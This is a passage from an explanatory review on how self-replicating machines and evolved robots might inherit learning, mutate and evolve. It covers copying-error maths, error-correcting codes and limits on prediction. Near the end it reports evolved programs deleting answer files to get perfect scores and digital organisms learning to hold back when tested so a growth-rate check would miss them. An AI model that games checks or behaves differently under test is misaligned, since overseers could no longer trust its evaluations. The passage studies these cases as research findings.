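A parent's experience can mislead its offspring if the environment changes. In a 1999 simulation by Sasaki and Tokoro, food could switch between nourishing and poisonous, and populations adapted better when they passed on less of what they had learned. But *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2024) found that Lamarckian inheritance helped simulated robots adapt when flat ground became rugged.

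de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, tried to explain the conflicting results. They simulated two-dimensional robots made of up to 25 soft blocks. Each block contained a copy of the same small network, with 321 adjustable numbers, so the controller fitted any body.

Every robot had 50 learning trials under either form of inheritance. With Lamarckian inheritance, offspring started from what their parent had learned. When robots learned by *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses earlier trials to predict which settings are worth trying next, a newborn first retested its parent's eight best combinations of settings. When they learned by reinforcement learning, it started from the settings of its parent's best trial. With purely genetic inheritance, a newborn received a slightly mutated copy of the settings its parent was born with.

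The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, with 100 robots in each of 100 generations:

- *Rugged ground.* The terrain changed by varying amounts between generations. Lamarckian inheritance did better in every case, although its advantage was largest when the ground did not change at all. A way of moving that works on one rough surface usually works on another.
- *Alternating direction.* Robots had to move right in one generation and left in the next, with no signal to tell them which. Genetic inheritance did better, because parents passed on movements that took their offspring the wrong way.
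- *Alternating direction with a sensor.* Each robot also received an input that indicated the correct direction. Lamarckian inheritance did better again. With reinforcement learning, it went from the worst of the four combinations to the best.

de Bruin and colleagues conclude that Lamarckian inheritance does worse only when changes demand conflicting behaviour and the robots cannot predict them. The alternation itself was perfectly regular, and anyone who knew the schedule could have predicted it. What mattered was whether a robot could detect the current direction. With the sensor, robots evolved controllers that worked in both directions, so the behaviour they inherited no longer went out of date.

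Robots can also gain experience from robots other than their parents. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026), robots with broadly similar bodies benefited more from skilled teachers than from teachers whose bodies most resembled their own. Inherited controllers are less useful when bodies differ greatly. A 2026 study by Muff, Miras and Eiben found that the benefits of Lamarckian inheritance shrank when selection favoured unusual bodies.

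### Inherited learning in machines that multiply

In these experiments, the facility or the software decides how many offspring there are. If machines reproduced by themselves, inherited learning could also affect how quickly they multiply. Wu, Li and Yu (2026) studied this in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, using simulated agents that have no designed bodies. Each agent occupies one of 1,024 sites on a grid and can rest, harvest energy or divide. It learns how rewarding each action is in 128 different situations and can pass some of this knowledge to its offspring.

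Wu and colleagues measured how long a population took to establish itself, which meant filling at least 95% of the grid in five successive samples. To test whether the content of the learning mattered, they compared learning with random changes of the same size. They allowed 512 inherited changes in each run and ran each version 20 times.

The clearest benefit of inherited learning was speed. With it, the population established itself in all 20 runs, after 2,290 rounds on average. When random changes were spread over the whole table of situations and actions instead, the population succeeded in at most two runs, but many of these changes affected situations that could never arise. A fairer comparison changed the same situations as learning did, by the same amount, and randomised only which actions the agent preferred. The population then succeeded in 18 of 20 runs but took about three times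 as long, with each failure counted as 20,000 rounds.

A further experiment showed that some of this speed came from inherited preferences. When the researchers erased these preferences in newborns, the population established itself in only six of 20 runs. Making the newborns learn faster recovered much of the loss, which suggests that inheritance helped partly by saving newborns from relearning what their parents knew.

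Inherited learning could also do harm. In one experiment, the researchers limited inherited changes to 1,024 and had parents give each offspring 65% of their energy instead of half. The population never established itself in 20 runs with inherited learning, but did so in 18 with random preferences. In other experiments, where parents could pass on what they learned without a limit, inherited learning was still faster. The result therefore depends on both what offspring inherit and when they stop inheriting new learning. Wu and colleagues also point out that an agent may learn to divide because division brings an immediate reward, even when repeated division is bad for the population.

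### The reality gap

Most of the evidence for inherited learning comes from simulation, and robots that work well in simulation often work less well once built, a difference called the *reality gap*. The gap comes from errors in pre-specified information. The people who write a simulator decide in advance how floors, motors and materials will behave, and evolution produces robots suited to those assumptions, including the mistaken ones. Jelisavcic and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms tend to exploit features of a simulated world even when these are physically implausible.

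Designers can discard robots whose behaviour the simulator probably predicts badly, but this often removes most of the best performers. According to *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020), the best robots often exploit the peculiarities of their bodies and surroundings, and these are also the hardest to simulate.

Learning after construction narrows the gap because the robot tests its behaviour with its real body on the real floor. It can adjust to a heavy part or a weak motor without anyone describing the problem beforehand. It could also correct for small manufacturing differences, which Ellery and Eiben's fixed weights cannot do.

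The Robot Baby project gives some evidence of this. Jelisavcic and colleagues used the same learning algorithm in simulation and in hardware, and the physical robots performed significantly worse. The team attributed the difference to broken motors, the weight of the robots' heads and the small enclosure, since the simulation used an endless plane. The physical robots still learned to cross the enclosure. But they learned from scratch, so the experiment does not show how much learning would narrow the gap for a robot that started with a controller from simulation.

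*Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) points out that evolving robots entirely in hardware avoids the gap between simulation and reality. But researchers usually conduct such experiments in simple laboratory settings, and a robot that evolved on a laboratory floor may fail outdoors for much the same reason as one that evolved in a poor simulation.

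Learning takes time, whereas a robot can apply a rule already in its genotype at once. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* proposes genotypes that change a robot's body and controller when its environment changes. The robot would not need repeated trials, nor would it forget old skills, as neural networks can when they learn new ones. Such a rule helps only if the robot can detect the change and a suitable response has already evolved. In 2013, Ellefsen found in simulations that learning does not evolve when the environment is too stable or too variable.

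Building robots takes too long for hardware to replace simulation altogether. Each run by de Bruin and colleagues involved 10,000 robots. At 12 hours per robot, one fabricator would need almost 14 years to build that many. Eiben therefore proposes evolving a physical and a simulated population together. Both would use the same form of genotype, so a physical robot and a simulated one could have offspring together in either world. The simulated population would search through many designs quickly, while the physical one would supply genes that had worked in reality and measurements for correcting the simulator. In 2021, he expected a fabricator, a training facility and an arena to be working together within five to ten years.

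## Do complete instructions prevent replicators from evolving?

Evolved robots differ from their parents because researchers deliberately alter the descriptions they are built from. Designers who want every generation to be the same would not alter the description, but it may still change.

Complete instructions prevent replicators from evolving only if every copy is exact or altered copies cannot reproduce. People write only the first machine's tape, and the machines make all the others. In copying the tape, they may introduce changes that their descendants inherit, which gives evolution the variation it needs.

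Von Neumann's automaton copies its tape exactly, because its cells always follow their rules. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, point out that it would therefore never evolve by itself. It can pass on a mutation, but nothing in its world produces one. A physical machine would have to cope with errors caused by radiation, electrical noise and wear.

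### How often copying fails

Suppose that a machine copies each bit of its description wrongly with probability R, independently of the other bits. It copies one bit correctly with probability 1 − R, and all L bits with probability (1 − R)^L. For small R, 1 − R is almost equal to e^(−R), so the copying fidelity is

F = (1 − R)^L ≈ e^(−RL).

The product RL is the average number of errors per copy. If the description becomes ten times longer, the error rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the same fidelity.

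For example, the tape in one implementation of von Neumann's automaton is 145,315 bits long, by Jose's count. Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit as routine in space systems. At that rate, RL is about 0.000145, so 99.985% of copies are exact.

In Ellery and Eiben's plan, each machine makes two others in each of 13 generations. If the parents keep working, the population triples each generation, from one machine to 3¹³ = 1,594,323. Building all these machines involves copying about 232 billion bits, which will introduce about 230 errors.

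The number of machines with an error is larger, because offspring inherit their parents' errors. In each generation two thirds of the machines are new, so an average machine's line of descent includes about 8.7 copying events (13 × 2/3). The chance of an error in at least one of them is about 8.7 × 0.000145, or 0.13%. If altered machines reproduce as well as the others, about 2,000 machines will carry an inherited error.

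Rare early errors raise this average. If one of the first two copies is faulty, a third of the final population inherits the fault. Most populations would have fewer than 2,000 altered machines.

Ellery and Eiben's published formula gives a larger population, 2,391,483, because it adds together the populations after each generation (3 + 9 + 27 and so on up to 3¹³). This counts a machine more than once if it survives for several generations.

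An error rate low enough for a short description may be too high for a long one. The NASA team estimated that the description of its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, each copy would contain 272 errors on average, and practically no copy would be exact.

### Correcting the errors

The error-correcting codes that Ellery and Eiben propose store extra bits so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to store the description three times and take a majority vote on each bit. If each stored bit is wrong with probability 10⁻⁶, the vote fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹². Over 232 billion bits, that gives an average of 0.7 wrong bits, so there is about an even chance that all 1.6 million machines receive the correct description.

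A *Hamming code* needs less memory. One version puts four bits of the description and three check bits into a block of seven. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in a different group of four positions. If one bit flips, every group that contains it will have an odd number of 1s. Each position belongs to a different combination of groups, so the machine can tell from the odd counts which bit to flip back. The method fails if two bits in the same block are wrong.

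The table compares these methods for the same tape and population:

| Error rate per stored bit | Protection | Bits stored per bit of description | Average number of faulty copying events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | None | 1 | 230 |
| 10⁻⁶ | None | 1 | 216,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Hamming code | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Vote among three copies | 3 | 0.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Vote among five copies | 5 | 0.000002 |

These figures assume that each machine corrects its description before copying it. If machines passed on all three versions without voting, each version would collect errors for up to 13 generations. The error rate after a final vote could then be 13² = 169 times higher.

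The figures are also based on the assumption that errors are independent, but real errors often come in bursts. Spacecraft handle bursts with *Reed–Solomon codes*, which group bits into symbols, so that several neighbouring errors may spoil only one symbol. A standard version adds 32 symbols to every 223 and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each resulting block. Ellery and Eiben note that engineers with enough memory available can make the error rate as low as they like by nesting one code inside another.

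Storing five copies of NASA's 272 billion bits on the Moon would take 1,360 tonnes of magnetic rings, with each bit held in a one-milligram ring. The machine also needs a decoding circuit. Ellery and Eiben estimate that an analogue neural decoder for one common type of code would need 514 neurons, which is more than the 302 in the worm whose nervous system they use as a guide for the whole controller.

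Spare copies can also help evolution. According to Freitas and Merkle, greater redundancy in a description is thought to make a replicator more evolvable. In the voting scheme, the copies cannot become different because the machine keeps comparing them. But if the voting circuit failed, one copy could continue to run the machine while the others changed freely.

Ellery and Eiben recommend five copies and several layers of codes, but they still expect some divergence in a growing population. They write that one way to view their scheme is that "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it".

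### Blocking altered copies

A machine could reject an altered description instead of repairing it. A *checksum* is a short number calculated from the whole description. Before building anything, the machine recalculates this number and compares it with the stored value. Freitas and Merkle suggest that if the two differ, the machine could stop construction, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. A good 32-bit checksum would miss only about one random alteration in four billion.

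Checksums work best with error correction, because every rejected copy is a lost machine. With an error rate of 10⁻⁶ and no correction, machines would reject 13.5% of their offspring. After 13 generations, the population would be about 467,000 instead of 1.6 million.

It also matters which machine does the checking. Suppose an error alters the part of the description that specifies the checking circuit. If each new machine checks itself, it will use the altered circuit, which may accept anything. If the parent checks the new tape before it starts building, its own circuit is still sound and should catch the error. An altered lineage could then begin only if the parent's circuit had also failed.

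### Changes without copying errors

Even a world without random errors can produce variation. In 1999 Hiroki Sayama published *evoloops*, which are based on Langton's self-copying loops and run on a grid with fixed rules. Sayama and Nehaniv explain that the variation comes from collisions between loops, which can change the instructions circulating inside them.

In Langton's world such accidents usually left debris. Sayama revised the rules so that loops survived more kinds of collision and dead loops dissolved, making room for others. Some altered loops could still reproduce, and those that reproduced faster became more common. The loops evolve even though the same starting pattern always leads to the same history.

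Replicators can also alter their own descriptions while copying them. LaBar, Adami and Hintze studied this in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) using Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. They generated three billion random programs and found 170 that could replicate. Even with all random errors switched off, most of these produced offspring of a different length because of how their own instructions worked.

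A careful designer would notice a program that miscopies itself in every generation. Collisions are harder to rule out, because designers would have to consider everything one machine might do to another's memory. Freitas and Merkle advise against letting different kinds of replicator exchange inherited information, and against sexual reproduction, which would mix the descriptions of two parents.

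### Are engineered machines too brittle to evolve?

An altered description cannot start a new line of machines if the machine built from it fails to reproduce. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argued that replicators made of tiny mechanical parts would be more brittle than organisms. He called building one that could evolve "a distinct and challenging goal".

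The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Freitas and Merkle, gave a reason to expect this. Organisms reached their present form through small mutations, and every intermediate form had to survive. Their designs are therefore a kind in which small changes often work. Human designers can skip the intermediate forms and choose a design whose parts fit together precisely, and a small random change is likely to ruin the fit.

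However, engineers also build machines to tolerate faults. A self-replicating factory with spare robot arms and generous safety margins can keep working when a part breaks. For the same reason, it may keep working when an error in its description slightly changes a part.

Brittleness also depends on what else the machine does. Taylor notes that in von Neumann's scheme, mutations outside the description of the additional device D usually stop reproduction. A machine that only copies itself has no D, while a lunar factory that also makes solar panels would have a large one, so a larger share of errors would leave the factory able to reproduce.

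### Blueprints and recipes

Because recipes allow both large and small variations, Freitas and Merkle recommend blueprints for machines that should not evolve.

Suppose a six-legged machine would reproduce faster if all its legs were longer. A recipe might specify the length once and repeat the step six times, so one error could lengthen every leg. A blueprint lists each leg separately, so six entries would have to change. If each change has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the chance of all six in one copy is 10⁻⁵⁴. The changes could also accumulate one at a time, but only if machines with uneven legs could still reproduce.

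A machine can survive some errors in its blueprint. It may work well with one slightly thinner panel, whereas an error in an early step of a recipe can ruin the whole body. So although blueprints make coordinated improvements less likely, they may let more altered machines survive.

Ellery and Eiben nevertheless consider direct descriptions much more brittle than descriptions of a growth process, which can tolerate mutations. They suggest that engineers might be able to design a replicator for which every mutation is fatal, though they have not designed one. They cite experiments in Avida as evidence that replication does not guarantee evolvability.

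### Replicators that barely evolve

In the cited experiments, LaBar and colleagues let populations descended from each of their 170 random replicators evolve for 1,000 generations. Most became more than twice as fit, meaning here that they reproduced faster. About 3% did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these "evolutionary sterile".

This is not enough to support Ellery and Eiben's claim. A replicator counted as sterile if its descendants failed to double their fitness, so the descendants of some sterile replicators may have improved a little. The experiment did not show that every mutation was fatal to sterile replicators.

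LaBar and colleagues also tested whether replicators with 15 instructions could evolve new abilities, specifically simple logical operations. All 58 random replicators did so in at least one of ten runs. A hand-written program of the same length did so in only one run, although it evolved two new abilities in that run. This is some evidence that designed replicators are less evolvable, but it comes from a single designed program, and most Avida experiments on evolution have started from hand-written programs.

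The way a program copies itself also affects how readily it evolves. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) divided random replicators into two classes and found that one was better at evolving faster replication. They traced the difference to the structure of the copying machinery. A designer might therefore be able to reduce evolvability by choosing the right copying method, without making all mutations fatal.

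### Every single mutation of one design

Ordinary Avida programs copy themselves directly, without using a separate description of themselves. Barry McMullin's group at Dublin City University wrote an Avida program that works like von Neumann's automaton. Half of its 644 instructions make up the working machine, and the other half are a coded description of that machine. To reproduce, the program decodes the description with a translation table to build the offspring's machine, then copies the description unchanged.

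In *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, Hasegawa (2015) tested every possible single change to this description. The description has 322 entries, each of which can be any of 28 symbols, so there are 322 × 27 = 8,694 mutants. An earlier attempt, reported in *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer* (Hasegawa and McMullin, 2013), had left some mutants unclassified because the software followed only one line of descendants. Hasegawa rewrote the software to follow both programs that result from each division.

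Of the 8,694 mutants, 7,787 (90%) could not found a growing population, 879 (10%) could, and 28 produced too many different descendants to classify. The result depended on which part of the machine the mutation changed:

| Part of the machine | Mutants | Able to found a growing population |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for decoding | 756 | 45 (6%) |
| Decoding | 4,482 | 222 (5%) |
| Preparation for copying | 1,404 | 322 (23%) |
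| Copying | 1,296 | 101 (8%) |
| Translation table | 756 | 189 (25%) |

The translation table has one entry for each of the 28 instructions, but the machine uses only 21 of them. Losing one of the other seven does no immediate harm, which accounts for all 189 successful mutants in the last row. Their descendants can no longer build anything that needs the lost instruction, so these mutations reduce the range of machines that the lineage can evolve into.

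The design is brittle, as one would expect of a program with only the parts it needs to reproduce. But 75 of the mutants, fewer than 1%, reproduced faster than the original, and 60 of these were more than twice as fast. Further mutations could add to the gain. In one case, a second mutation raised the reproduction rate from 1.37 to 1.78 times that of the original.

If the same proportions applied to the 230 faulty copies in the earlier example, about 23 would start new lines, and about two of these would reproduce faster than the original. A variant that arose in the eighth generation and reproduced twice as fast would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 descendants by the end, counting itself, instead of 3⁵ = 243. Designers could expect fewer than one working variant only if more than 99.5% of errors were fatal or the error rate were lower. There is no reason to think a physical machine would have the same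 proportions as this program, but the calculation shows why making most errors fatal may not be enough to prevent evolution.

In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa describe how a single mutation turned their program into an ordinary self-copier, which no longer decoded anything. The self-copiers took over because they saved the time decoding takes, and the change was practically irreversible. McMullin and Hasegawa had not expected one mutation to be enough.

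This shortcut exists because Avida provides a ready-made instruction for copying, so a program of 15 instructions can replicate. A metal machine could not skip construction this way, but it might take other shortcuts, such as leaving out equipment it needs for its work but not for reproduction.

Von Neumann's automaton can also survive some mutations. In *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, Yinusa and Nehaniv changed its tape in a simulator and followed the results over several generations. Sayama and Nehaniv report that some changes were fatal, some were inherited without affecting reproduction, and some led to more complex descendants. Yinusa and Nehaniv chose the mutations, so the experiment does not show how often random ones would succeed.

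Machines that cannot multiply may still take up space and materials. Hasegawa describes "pathological constructors", mutants that survive each division but produce only sterile offspring. Their numbers do not grow exponentially, but the sterile machines can accumulate and crowd out others. Brittleness would keep such a line from evolving, but the line could still waste materials.

### Faults that bypass the instructions

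The inherited changes discussed so far are all changes to the instructions. A machine could also pass on a fault in its body while its instructions stay correct. The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, gives the example of a badly made robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same defect.

Yudkowsky compares this to *prions*, proteins that cause diseases such as Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. A prion has the same sequence of amino acids as a healthy protein but a different shape, and contact with it can make healthy proteins take on the harmful shape without any change to the DNA.

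Machines could inherit faults through their measuring tools. Suppose that a machine's ruler is 1% too long and the machine uses it to make a ruler for its offspring. The new ruler will also be 1% too long, although the description specifies the right length. Error-correcting codes and checksums would not detect the fault, because the description contains no error. If machines with longer rulers happened to build parts that let them reproduce faster, selection would favour the fault.

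Small errors could also accumulate. If each generation adds a random error of typically 0.01% to the ruler it inherits, the typical error after n generations is √n times as large, or about 0.036% after 13 generations and 0.1% after 100. If each generation could also remove half of the error it inherits, the typical error would level off at just under 0.012%.

Designers could remove the inherited error by giving every generation a standard that does not come from its parent. For example, the wavelength of light from a particular element is the same everywhere, so a machine could use it to make a correct ruler even if its parent's was wrong. But the machine would need an instrument to measure the wavelength, and faults in that instrument could also be inherited.

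Another solution is to use parts that either fit or don't. A slightly inaccurate arm can still join two toy bricks correctly, because the bricks' shapes determine their final positions. Robots such as Molecubes use modules made by people, so a parent cannot pass on a defect in its own motors. A machine with high closure makes its own parts, so it lacks this protection.

Body faults are also limited in what they can transmit. A ruler can become longer or shorter, but it cannot carry the design of a new device, as a tape can. Inherited body faults are therefore much less likely than changes to the tape to build up new abilities.

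Defects passed from one copier to the next could still make changes to the tape more common. Suppose a machine's copier is slightly misaligned and builds other misaligned copiers. If this raised the error rate per bit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, the share of copies in its line that contain a new error would rise from 0.015% to 13.5%. A parent could detect the problem by testing each new copier on a known pattern of bits, if its own test equipment worked.

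Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design to ensure that no likely change leads to another working machine. Such an audit is at least possible to define for descriptions. Hasegawa tested all 8,694 single changes to one small program. A tape of 145,315 bits has 145,315 possible single-bit errors and about 10.6 billion possible pairs of errors, and simulating a whole factory for each would be a huge task. Faults in the body can't be completely listed, because a lever can be bent by any amount in any direction.

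## Can designers predict replicators that learn or evolve?

Checking every likely mutation would show which altered machines could still reproduce, but not what they would do. Designers may want to predict what one machine will do, how many machines there will be, and what later generations will be like. Being able to predict one of these does not guarantee being able to predict the others. For example, a brewer can predict how much yeast a vat will hold without knowing what any single cell will do.

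### What a known program leaves open

A designer who wrote a machine's program may still not know how the machine will behave. Part of the reason is *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns general-purpose computers, which can run any program. Rice proved that if some programs' outputs have a property and others' don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its output has that property. For example, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever order a robot to dig outside its site.

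The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the digging rule. To find out whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P with its outputs switched off and then makes the robot dig outside the site. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

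Rice's theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but designers can still prove things about one program, especially if they keep it simple. For example, a neural network with fixed weights and no loops always finishes its calculation, so the theorem doesn't prevent designers from checking it. Real computers also have finite memories, so in principle one could examine every state a machine can be in, but a memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.

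Behaviour also depends on inputs. A robot with ten sensors, each with 256 possible readings, can receive 256¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations at any moment. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. If the robot remembers earlier readings, testers must also consider sequences of combinations. Designers can sometimes avoid testing every case by proving that the robot behaves acceptably over a whole range of readings. If the program is fixed, what they establish about one machine applies to every copy, apart from differences in manufacture.

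### How identical machines grow apart

Learning makes one machine's behavior a weaker guide to how its copies will behave. *Pólya's urn*, a standard model in probability theory, shows that identical machines can come to behave differently even in identical surroundings. For example, a robot could choose between two equally good paths by drawing a token at random from a bag that starts with one token for each path. After each trip, the robot puts the token back and adds another for the path it took. After 100 trips, it is equally likely to have taken the left path any number of times from 0 to 100. A thousand identical robots would therefore develop very different habits.

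More complicated learners can differ in more ways. For example, Wu and colleagues' simulated agents learn which of three actions to prefer in each of 128 situations, so there are 3¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁶¹ possible sets of preferences.

Learning can also make machines more alike. If one of two paths is much shorter and every robot tries both often enough, they should all come to prefer the shorter one. Designers may therefore be able to predict how well learning machines will perform a task, even when they cannot predict which of several equally good methods each machine will use.

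Learning therefore changes how machines must be tested. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of learners have acquired a dangerous habit, testers would need to examine about 300 at random and find it in none, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. In Ellery and Eiben's planned population of about 1.6 million machines, 1% would still be 16,000 machines. The result would also go out of date as the machines continued to learn.

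Good performance does not show what a machine has learned. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some agents scored highly while ignoring most of what their sensors detected. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by eating every second object.

### Does more information make a replicator less safe?

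Freitas and Merkle claim that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more diverse sources, and as they pass on more versatile memories to their offspring. They give no data for either claim.

The claim about inheritance has the stronger argument. A mistaken sensor reading can affect all of a machine's descendants if the machine stores it and passes it on, but affects only that machine if it is erased after use. Wu and colleagues' results only partly support this concern, since inherited learning kept populations from establishing themselves in one experiment but helped them in others.

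The claim about sources is weaker, because extra information can prevent mistakes, as when a second thermometer reveals that the first is broken. In de Bruin and colleagues' simulations, inherited learning no longer misled robots once they had a sensor for the correct direction.

Who controls a source also matters. Freitas and Merkle count reprogramming as a simple form of learning from the environment, yet they see a safety advantage in the broadcast architecture, where every instruction comes from outside, and they prefer a single source of control. Their claim is more convincing if it applies to sources that designers neither control nor check.

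Machines with few sources of information can still be hard to analyse. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, warns that even a thermostat steers many starting conditions towards a few outcomes. A replicator might contain feedback mechanisms that do the same without its designers recognising it.

### When a fixed design fails

The opposing argument is that a machine that cannot adapt may fail badly when conditions change. Suppose 1,000 machines run the same program and cannot learn. If a change has a 10% chance of making that program fail, it has a 10% chance of making all the machines fail. If 1,000 machines that learn each had an independent 10% chance of failing, about 100 would fail, and the chance of losing them all would be practically zero.

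Which is better depends on what happens when a machine fails. If a failed machine just stops, the learners are safer, because most of them keep working. If a failed machine injures someone, the fixed machines have a 90% chance of causing no injuries, but the learners are almost certain to cause some. Real learners would not fail entirely independently, because they start with the same program.

A constant environment can also leave an evolving population poorly prepared for change. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, evolved self-copying programs in Avida for about 30,000 generations. They then took the most common program in each population and examined every possible mutant with one or two changes, more than three million per program. When the environment had alternated between two sets of rewarded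 tasks about every 30 generations, a median of 45,802.5 mutants were perfectly suited to the other set. When the environment had stayed constant, the median was 1 for populations evolved with one set of tasks, and there were no such mutants for populations evolved with the other. When the rewarded tasks had changed at random, the median was 16, so changing conditions prepared populations mainly for conditions that recurred.

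Taylor and Dorin doubt that designers can foresee every situation, but in *The Next Evolution* they also warn that even very simple evolving replicators could threaten existing life by taking its materials, energy and space.

### How many machines there will be

While a population is growing freely, its size depends strongly on how fast the machines reproduce. Ellery and Eiben's population reaches 1.6 million only if each machine makes two others per generation. If the machines average 1.9 instead, which is 5% fewer, the final population is about 1.03 million, or 36% smaller.

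Population sizes can become easier to forecast once a resource runs short. Since 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) explain that each day they move 1% of every population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose is gone. This hundredfold growth takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 6.6 generations a day. Mutants that grow faster use up the glucose sooner, but the amount of glucose still limits how large the population can get.

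Such a limit lasts only as long as the replicators depend on that resource. Interactions between replicators can also make their numbers harder to predict. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* notes that both chance and complex dynamics make prediction harder.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Lenski's experiment also shows that fitness gains in later generations can be fairly predictable. All 12 populations descend from nearly identical bacteria and live in the same conditions. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that fitness, measured by how fast the bacteria grow in competition, rose by about 70% in a typical population over 50,000 generations. Two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent.

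Researchers had fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations, where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is time in generations:

- *Hyperbolic model:* w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431). Fitness levels off at about 1.7.
- *Power law:* w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950. Gains become smaller but never stop.

Lenski and colleagues tested these formulas with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the actual gain was 5.1%. The power law predicted 3.9%, much closer than the hyperbolic model's 1.3%.

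This test used only nine populations. The standard method of measuring fitness no longer worked in the other three, one of which had evolved an ability that no formula for average fitness would have predicted. After about 31,000 generations, this population began to feed on citrate, which had always been in the growth medium but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Lenski reports that none of the others had done so after 66,000 generations, and Minnich and Hovde (2025) report in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further cases had appeared since.

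Although each population had undergone billions of mutations, the ability to use citrate was rare because it required a rearrangement of DNA that switched on a gene for taking in citrate. The bacteria could grow well on citrate only if they also had certain other mutations.

One case gives only a rough estimate of how often the ability evolves. By 66,000 generations, the populations had spent about 757,000 generations in total without it. If the chance per generation were constant, the estimated rate would be one in 757,000, but one case would also be statistically compatible with a rate 40 times lower or five times higher. An event that is unlikely in one population can be almost certain to happen in at least one of many. At the estimated rate, about 80 of 1,000 separate populations would evolve the ability within 66,000 generations.

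The genetic changes were also only partly predictable. In populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered proteins were in 2% of the protein-coding genes. But two populations very rarely had exactly the same mutation.

### Parasites and unexpected solutions

The ecologist Tom Ray started Tierra, his world of self-copying programs, with an 80-instruction ancestor that only copied itself. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of these instructions perform no operation. They serve, in groups of four, as markers that let the program find its beginning, end and copying routine.

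Copying errors produced shorter programs, which a designer might have expected to succeed because they take less time to copy. According to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the 80-instruction ancestor. The difference in length alone would explain only a factor of about 3.6 (80/22).

Parasites also appeared. These programs had lost their copying routine but could use a neighbour's, because programs find routines by searching for markers. Other programs became immune, and hyper-parasites evolved that stole energy. Ray had written the ancestor and the rules of its world, yet he told Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types."

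Designers today have less reason to be surprised by parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* points out that similar kinds of interaction recur in different artificial worlds and in nature. A designer might expect some form of parasitism but be unable to predict when it will appear or how it will work.

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 further surprises, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Instead they evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. In another project, software evolved repairs to faulty programs, and researchers scored the programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and then it and all the others received perfect scores.

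Testing can change what evolves. Charles Ofria wanted to stop organisms in a digital world from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then varied the inputs, but some organisms performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment.

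The collection does not show how often surprises happen, because researchers submitted cases they found striking. In many of the cases, as with the bacteria, researchers could expect the measured score to improve but could not predict how.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have compared many runs or environments to find which results recur. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated gene networks to produce target patterns. For each of 105 pairs of targets, they compared populations whose target alternated between the two with populations whose target stayed the same. Alternating the targets consistently increased average fitness and made individuals more robust to mutation. Its effect on the fittest individuals varied from pair to pair, and no obvious feature of the targets explained why.

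Petak and colleagues did find one useful predictor, the variation in fitness among a leading network's mutants under the next target. After they removed two outliers, it explained about half the differences they were studying. But to measure it, they had to evolve the population and then test its mutants, so it would not help a designer who wanted a forecast before starting.

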